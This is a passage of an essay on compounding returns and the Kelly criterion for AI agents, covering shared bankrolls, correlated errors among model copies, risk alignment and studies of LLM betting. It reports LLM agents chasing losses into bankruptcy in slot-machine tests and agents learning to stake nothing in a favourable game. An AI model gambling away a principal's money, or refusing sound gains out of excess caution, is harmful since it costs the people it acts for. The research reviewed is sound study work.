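The ergodicity argument concerns a single player, who gains nothing when other players win. But one owner may run a hundred copies of the same agent at once and collect all their winnings, so the average across the copies can reflect what the owner earns. How closely the owner's results follow that average depends on whether the copies share their money and whether they win and lose together.

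### Copies that share their money

Suppose two copies of an agent have $100 each and stake everything in the compounding coin game, each on its own coin. After every round they put their money together and split it equally. If both win, each has $150, and if both lose, each has $60. Half the time one wins and the other loses, which leaves each with $105. The average logarithmic growth per round is therefore

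¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002,

compared with −0.053 for one player. With three copies it is +0.016, and as the number of copies rises it approaches ln 1.05, or about +0.049. The table converts these figures to percentages and adds the Kelly stake for each copy, assuming that nobody can borrow.

| Copies sharing after every round | Growth per round at full stakes | Kelly stake for each copy |
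|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | 25% |
| 2 | −0.2% | 49% |
| 3 | +1.6% | 73% |
| 5 | +3.0% | 100% |
| 10 | +4.0% | 100% |
| Very many | +5.0% | 100% |

From five copies upwards, maximising growth and maximising expected value lead to the same stake, which is everything.

*An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives the general result. If the expected value of each copy's bankroll grows at a rate μ with volatility σ, then the bankrolls of *N* copies that share after every step grow at μ − σ²/(2*N*). Sharing leaves the expected value unchanged and divides the volatility drag by *N*. This doesn't require several agents, since one agent that spreads its bankroll over three coins grows it exactly as fast as three copies that share.

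Sharing also protects against going broke when returns are additive. In the version of the game that pays $50 or costs $40 and ends when the money runs out, a player who starts with $100 has a 57% chance of eventually going broke. If ten copies pool their $100 each and bet on separate coins, the chance that they ever go broke is below 0.7%. If all ten bet on the same coin, the chance is 57% again.

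### Copies with separate accounts

An owner who never moves money between the copies loses most of this benefit. A hundred copies that start with $100 each and stake everything on separate coins have an expected total of about $1.3 million after 100 rounds, whether or not they share money. The typical total is about $1.2 million with sharing but only around $70,000 without it, because most of the expected value comes from winning streaks so rare that a hundred copies will probably not include one. After 1,000 rounds, the hundred separate accounts would typically hold less than a cent in total.

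Sharing works because it moves money from copies that have just won to copies that have just lost, so one copy's later losses can't destroy most of the total. If the hundred copies share only every tenth round, their money still grows by nearly 5% a round.

If one copy has just won and holds $150 while the other holds $60, an equal split would leave each with $105, so the winner would expect to earn more by leaving with its $150. Peters and Adamou point out that a winner who maximises its own expected value therefore has good reason to stop sharing. An owner of both copies doesn't care which one holds the money and can order the transfer.

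### How often do copies fail together?

If all the copies bet on one coin, sharing achieves nothing, because there are never winners and losers in the same round. Growth stays at −5.1% a round however many copies there are. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. When every pair of copies has outcomes with correlation ρ, Peters and Adamou show that sharing multiplies the volatility drag by

[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*.

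As *N* grows, this factor falls towards ρ but not below it, because adding copies can't remove the risk they share.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of the same factor to calculate how many independent forecasters a group of agents is equivalent to. The agents all ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B, started with $100 each and carried their wealth through 50 questions. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Increasing the group from five agents to forty hardly raised that number. Agents running different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

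We can work out what these correlations would do in the coin game using a model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). In that model, all the copies share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise have independent outcomes.

| Correlation | Ten copies are worth | Growth per round, ten copies at full stakes | Growth per round, very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +4.0% | +5.0% |
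| 0.40 (different models) | 2.2 | +0.3% | +0.8% |
| 0.70 (same model) | 1.4 | −2.5% | −2.2% |
| 1 | 1 | −5.1% | −5.1% |

No number of copies makes full stakes sustainable if the correlation between them is above about 0.48. The Kelly stake for each copy is roughly the single-player stake multiplied by the number of independent copies the group is equivalent to. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 should therefore stake about 34% each, not much more than the 25% for one player.

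Begin and colleagues used small models, and their questions were written around common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. Stronger models are more accurate but seem to share more of their remaining errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), models read the opening of a game of Hanabi, in which players cooperate, and inferred which of two conventions each teammate used to interpret hints. When Claude Opus 5.5 had evidence about a teammate, it was wrong 11% of the time. Three independent readers with that error rate would all be wrong about 0.15% of the time, but three copies of Opus were all wrong 9% of the time. By this measure, the three copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent readers. Three copies of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, which was wrong 32% of the time, were equivalent to 1.6. Letting Opus use 13 times as many tokens to think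 made no difference.

Mixing models only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems.

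Shared information can also make copies fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated markets in which copies of one model traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Normally, the more copies took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when every copy read the same false commentary, which called the asset overvalued by 25–30%, a market of only copies mispriced it five to seven times as much as random traders did.

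However, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that agents running the same model still made noticeably different price predictions in simulated asset markets. All these measurements also come from agents that faced the same question or asset. Copies that bet on unrelated events or run shops in different cities should have less correlated profits, although a shared blind spot could still hurt all of them. But ten copies that independently back Arsenal will win or lose together, so an owner should measure the correlation between the copies' profits and losses as well as between their answers.

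Correlated errors sometimes help the owner. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared ones. If it fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Independent errors are therefore better for an owner whose copies check each other's work, and shared errors are better for one who needs every copy to succeed.

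### Individual and shared risks in evolution

Biologists draw the same distinction. Suppose a type of plant leaves an average of 1.5 descendants in a good spot and 0.6 in a bad one, with equal chances of each. If each plant's luck is independent, good and bad spots average out within every generation, and a large population grows by 5% a generation. If the weather gives all the plants a good or bad year together, the factors of 1.5 and 0.6 multiply across generations, and the population shrinks by about 5.1% a generation in the long run.

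Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concludes that natural selection favours less aversion to risks that individuals face separately than to risks that they share. Selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse for every individual. If the independent plants left only 1.49 descendants with good luck and 0.59 with bad, each would do worse than a plant with the same luck in the shared weather, but their population would grow by 4% a generation while the other shrank.

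*Bet-hedging* is a strategy that lowers a lineage's average number of offspring but raises its long-run growth. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* discusses a species that can place its offspring in two habitats. The risky habitat multiplies them by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third, while the steady one always multiplies them by 0.98. A lineage that uses only the steady habitat shrinks by 2% a generation, and one that uses only the risky habitat grows by about 0.27%. The best split puts about 85% of offspring in the risky habitat and grows by 0.35%, which makes it a Kelly stake even though the "safe" option shrinks on its own.

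*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains another form of bet-hedging, in which individuals of the same genotype vary more, so a bad year doesn't affect them all equally. An owner makes a similar trade by replacing some copies of the best model with weaker but different models. With the correlations in the table above, ten mixed agents at full stakes would lose money more slowly than ten copies of one model even if mixing cut the edge from 5% to 3%.

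### Whose stock is at risk?

Most agents handle someone else's money, and the balance they can see may be a small part of what that person owns. A client with $1 million might give an agent a $10,000 account to play the coin game. Based on the account alone, the Kelly stake is $2,500, for an expected profit of $125 a round. But staking the full $10,000 risks only 1% of the client's wealth, so volatility drag offsets only 2% of the expected gain. The agent should therefore stake the whole account, for an expected profit of $500.

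This assumes that the client will refill the account after a loss. If not, the account compounds on its own, and full stakes would typically ruin it.

The opposite mistake can happen when the client has many agents. If 50 copies each hold $10,000 of the client's $1 million and all stake it on the same coin, the client is risking 50%, the point at which long-run growth stops. Each copy would correctly calculate that its account is 1% of the client's wealth. Setting the right stake requires seeing every account and knowing how correlated the bets are.

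The copies may also work for different clients, who don't share their winnings. A company might run the coin-game agent for 10,000 customers with $100 each. At full stakes, the expected balance grows while the typical customer loses almost everything. Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020), in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy*, describe a similar gap in national economies, where average income can grow faster than a typical person's income. A company that considers all its customers together would choose full stakes, while a customer who wants long-run growth would choose 25%.

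In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls the question of whom an agent acts for the "moral proxy problem". An agent that acts for one user should consider that user's possible outcomes, whereas one that acts for its designer might consider the combined effect of all the copies. The shorter LSE article *how should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) adds that the two views can lead to different choices under risk even when the copies don't affect one another.

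### Matching an agent to its user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), from Rethink Priorities, examines how cautious an agent should be on a user's behalf. It distinguishes *proxy agents* from *off-the-shelf tools*. A proxy agent acts in its user's name, for example when arranging meetings, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is like a pension fund, in that the developer sets the levels of risk on offer and users choose among them.

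When returns compound, an agent needs to know the user's wealth as well as their attitude to risk. Two users with logarithmic utility might each give the agent a $10,000 account and want different stakes on the same bet. A user whose entire savings are in the account would want to stake $2,500, while a millionaire would want to stake the full $10,000.

When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, they can assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this rule with the example of a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an overly cautious agent also harms its user, by taking away a chance of gains. Treating that as the lesser harm is already risk-averse. The millionaire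 whose agent stakes $2,500 instead of $10,000 gives up $375 a round in expected profit for almost no reduction in risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that automation may weaken the case for caution by letting people take the same kind of risk many times. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750 but accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a toss (they give it as $250), and the chance of losing money over a hundred independent tosses is about 7%. This reasoning depends on additive returns and independent outcomes. If a hundred copies of an agent all bet on the same toss, the user has a 50% chance of losing $75,000.

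The report recommends that developers of off-the-shelf tools publish track records so that users can compare risk. An average across users would be misleading if returns compound, as in the coin game, so developers should also report the median.

An agent may also have resources of its own, as in Forethought's proposal to pay AI systems for cooperating. The cost then depends on whether a running copy, or *instance*, values pay that goes to other instances of the same model. If it values their pay as much as its own, paying one instance 10 cents a day is enough to secure the cooperation of all of them. If it doesn't value their pay at all, each needs its own 10 cents, so 1,000 instances would cost $100 a day. Forethought recommends paying every instance, because this works in both cases and costs little compared with the value of the work.

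## Do trained agents adjust their risk-taking to compounding returns?

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximise the expected total reward of an episode. If the reward is money, this goal favours full stakes in the compounding coin game, however long the game lasts. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because a larger stake raises the expected reward in every round. Nor does training on single rounds with a fresh $100 each time, because the agent never experiences a loss that shrinks its later winnings.

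Agents trained on expected reward learn caution when the task itself makes early losses hard to recover from, as the limit on sales does in the vending business. The coin game has no such limit.

### What a standard algorithm learns from the coin game

A learning algorithm learns from a finite number of games rather than from the formula, so it might settle on safer stakes by accident. In a 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves an agent's behaviour in many small steps. The agent chose its stake in each round and trained for 100,000 episodes. They then ran the trained agent through 100 games of 1,000 rounds, each starting with $100, and repeated the experiment with two other rewards.

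| Reward for each round of training | Median final stock | Mean final stock |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dollars | $0.00025 | $115 |
| Change in the logarithm of the stock | $5,645 | $15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | $17,517 | $956,884 |

With the dollar reward, the median stock shrank by about 1.3% a round, which is slower than the 5.1% at full stakes but still enough to wipe out almost every agent. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same agent a million times, its mean rose to about $48,000, because a million games include a few enormous wins that usually don't occur in 100 games. They think the agent also had some of these wins during training, which made risky stakes look valuable.

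The logarithmic reward makes the Kelly stake of 25% optimal, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent learns that stake. A constant stake of 25% would give a median of about $49,800. The agent's median was well below this, and its median and mean were roughly what a constant stake of 10% would produce, so it was probably too cautious. In some training runs, agents with transformed rewards got stuck at a stake of zero.

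Average-reward learning gives the right answer for the delivery robot but still leads to full stakes here, because it takes the expected value first and only then lets time go to infinity. At full stakes, the expected gain per round is

100 × (1.05^*T* − 1)/*T*,

which grows without limit, although any single agent's average gain tends to zero. Reversing the order would rule out full stakes but still wouldn't find the Kelly stake. At any stake between zero and 50%, a single agent's stock eventually grows exponentially, so its average gain in dollars per round is infinite too. To choose between these stakes, the agent has to compare growth rates.

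### Learning a transformation of the stock

The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues reviews three remedies. One replaces the dollar reward with a reward based on the transformation *h*, which can also serve as a diagnostic for compounding. In the coin game, the agent first plays one long game at full stakes, and the algorithm calculates *h* from the record of the agent's stock. The agent then trains again, and its reward for each round is the change in *h*.

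The median in the last row of the table is higher than the median with the logarithm. But the logarithm is the exact transformation for this game, so the difference probably comes from chance in training.

Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in reacher it steers a jointed arm towards a target. They used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the agent only after an episode ends, and recalculated *h* after every episode. To test how well the agents handled change, they made the pole or arm longer after training. With a pole twice as long, the modified agent came slightly closer to the maximum score than the standard one. With the longer arm, the modified agent still succeeded, while the standard one scored close to the minimum.

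These results are promising for robustness, but they provide little evidence about compounding. Cart-pole gives a point for every step the pole stays up, and the agent has no accumulated resource to stake. The method also needs a full record of an episode's returns before it can learn, so it doesn't suit algorithms that update after every step.

A fixed transformation of the reward can make an agent far too cautious. Baumann and colleagues gave the coin-game agent an exponential reward, which researchers often use to discourage risk-taking. This reward has the same shape as Forethought's CARA utility. The agent consistently learned to stake nothing, even though the game was favourable.

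### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual objective but add a second term:

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × time-average growth rate.

The designer chooses λ, a number between zero and one that sets the weight of the growth rate. The agent can't observe its long-run growth rate, so as a rough substitute it adds up its rewards over a window of *N* steps and takes the *N*th root of the total, keeping the sign. It mixes this number with the ordinary reward whenever it updates its estimate of how good an action is.

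This favours smaller stakes because taking square roots shrinks a large win more than it shrinks smaller losses. Over a window of two rounds at full stakes, a player with $100 faces four equally likely outcomes: a gain of $125, two losses of $10 and a loss of $64. The average is a gain of $10.25, but the square roots of these amounts, keeping their signs, are 11.2, −3.2, −3.2 and −8, which average −0.8. At a stake of 25%, the average gain falls to $2.52, but the average root rises to +0.8.

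The substitute isn't a true growth rate, though, because it depends on how much the player starts with. Two wins at a stake of 25% raise the stock by about 27%, but the score is 5.2 for a player with $100 and 16.3 for a player with $1,000.

With λ set to one, the agent learned a winning strategy in the coin game. Sheng and Baumann also tested the method on cart-pole and on lunar lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. For most values of λ, it raised the median score above the standard algorithm's, and it also raised the mean. Like the tasks used to test the learned transformation, neither of these involves a stock that compounds. The method currently works only when the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, and the designer must tune both λ and *N*.

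### Repeating the choice within an episode

Bert Verbruggen, Arne Vanhoyweghen and Vincent Ginis change the training episode without changing the reward. Their agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one, each of which multiplies its money. Standard training ends the episode after one choice, but in their method the agent faces the same choice several times in a row, carries its money forward, and learns from the whole sequence.

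Suppose the safe option leaves the agent's money unchanged and the risky one multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises expected value should take the risk when the chance of the bad outcome is below 56%, while one that maximises growth should take it only below 44%. Baumann and colleagues report that standard algorithms settle on the expected-value threshold in this kind of task, but that agents trained on repeated choices settle near the growth threshold. Training on repeated rounds also led to better results in the coin game than training on single rounds.

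It is less clear that these agents are cautious for the right reason. Repeating the choice doesn't change their goal, and with a 50% chance of the bad outcome, the gamble still has the higher expected value however many rounds there are. Baumann and colleagues explain that very large wins become very rare in long sequences, so the agent experiences something close to the typical result. It becomes cautious because it hardly ever sees the wins that make up most of the expected value. An agent with far more training might see enough of them to start gambling again, as the PPO agent seems to have done. The method also has to learn how the stock changes over time, which is hard in complex environments.

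### Log-wealth rewards in additive tasks

If designers know that returns compound, they can reward an agent for the change in the logarithm of its stock at each step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial stock. An agent that maximises its expected total reward therefore maximises the expected logarithm of its final stock, which is the Kelly objective. *KellyBench* rewards its betting agents this way.

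However, the agent keeps this objective even where returns are additive. If its principal supplies a fresh $100 every morning for one round of the coin game, the agent still stakes only $25 a day. Over 250 working days, this caution costs the principal about $940 in expected earnings, with no gain in growth to offset it.

When wealth does carry over, the agent's unnecessary caution fades as it gets richer. Suppose the agent has one round left and can either take a certain $4 or accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $50 and losing $40. The gamble is worth $5 on average, but an agent with a log-wealth reward takes the $4 unless it has more than $1,008.

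The same difference can show what an agent is maximising. In *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, the economics blogger Collins uses the additive coin bet to distinguish a person with logarithmic utility from one who maximises growth. In the table, each agent has $100 and must either play at full stakes or refuse.

| What the agent maximises | Win 50% or lose 40% of the stock | Win $50 or lose $40 |
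|---|---|---|
| Expected dollars | Plays | Plays |
| Expected log wealth | Refuses | Refuses |
| Time-average growth | Refuses | Plays |

Only the growth-maximiser changes its answer when returns start to compound. An agent with a log-wealth reward belongs in the middle row. The learned transformation is meant to put an agent in the bottom row, because *h* is nearly linear when returns are additive.

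### Do language models notice compounding?

No published study seems to have given language models the same gamble with both additive and compounding returns, as the Copenhagen experiment did with people. The available tests cover only part of the question.

In one-off gambles, newer models increasingly calculate the expected value. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered OpenAI's models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a smaller guaranteed amount. GPT-4.1 accepted as little as about 7.6 tokens in place of the gamble, while GPT-5.6 required about 9.5, which is as close to risk-neutral as the test could measure. Early models were also closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned in writing before answering, which suggests that they were working out the average. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and also found that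 those built to reason came closer to maximising the expected payoff than conversational ones. Training in mathematical reasoning appeared to be a key factor.

A model that applies this habit to every round of the coin game will stake everything. But not every model has the habit to the same degree. Claude Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of a gamble's expected value when it chose for a human, and less when it chose for itself. Some models also stayed firmly cautious when a scenario spelled out a serious consequence, such as a bridge closing. They may therefore respond better to an explicit warning of a permanent loss than to compounding, which they would have to work out.

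In the task used in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players stake a share of their current score on the box's colour. If a correct guess wins the amount staked, as in the usual version of this task, the Kelly stake is 20% when six boxes are one colour and 80% when nine are. People staked about 25% at six to four and much more at nine to one. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% at all odds. Staking that much in repeated six-to-four rounds would shrink a typical score by about 41% a round. Both models still had the highest total scores over the rounds they played.

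Repetition can even encourage larger bids. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to enter the St Petersburg lottery, which has an infinite expected payout. The median bid for a single game was $10 or $20, depending on the models' settings. When told they had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, about half of the models bid $100 a game, the most they could afford. At that price, a player typically gets back less than $1,000 of the $10,000.

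Huang and colleagues also varied the player's wealth in the original game. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, which gives the same answer as Peters's time average, implies a maximum bid of about $7.80 for someone with $100 and $14.20 for someone with $10,000. Thirteen of the 28 models bid nearly all their money, and ten responded weakly or not at all to the difference in wealth. These results show that many models ignore what share of their wealth they are risking, but the game doesn't test compounding directly because its prizes don't grow with the player's wealth.

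*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds on which of eight equally likely outcomes would occur, carrying their wealth forward. The winners of each round split the pool. One copy received a reliable clue that ruled out four of the outcomes, and in at least four of five runs it ended with almost all the money. It must have spread its bets, as Kelly recommends, because betting everything on one outcome each time would have lost three rounds in four and soon left it broke. But the experiment had no additive version of the market for comparison, so it can't show whether the agent spread its bets because returns compounded.

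### When the right stake is zero

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet anything from $5 to $100. The games used various combinations of instructions and hints.

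With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they chose their own bets, the rate was between 5% and 72%. Part of this increase could reflect larger bets, so Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison with three of the models. In one group of games, the models always bet the maximum, and in the other they could bet any amount up to it. Models that could choose still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points. They bet smaller amounts but kept playing longer.

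A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model with the 72% rate, changed one rule at a time.

| Betting rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to its whole $100 each round | 80% |

The damage came from being able to choose again after a loss. With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change its stake, it played about 16 rounds. Across all six models, a single loss led them to bet a 58% larger share of their balance in the next round. In a similar comparison, Gemma-2-9B went bankrupt in 1% of games with a fixed stake and 15% when it could change its stake. Some of this difference may come from whether Gemma started betting at all, since it placed a bet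 in only 21 of its 100 fixed-stake games.

The Kelly formula gives 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −5%, so the best stake is zero. An agent that maximises expected dollars should also refuse to play, so betting here isn't specifically a failure to apply the Kelly criterion. A player who had to reach a fixed target might have a reason to bet at these odds, but would do best with a few large bets. When GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70, it instead averaged $15 to $20 a bet for 17 to 20 rounds. It wagered roughly $250 to $400 in total, which cost it $25 to $40 on average.

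Setting targets didn't restrain the models either. In a separate investment game, asking them to set their own goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and they often raised those goals as they played.

The six models, which include GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are all small or old. Newer models that calculate expected values reliably may well refuse to play. Even among these six, explicitly telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies in every model that had any, but telling them to maximise the final balance did not.
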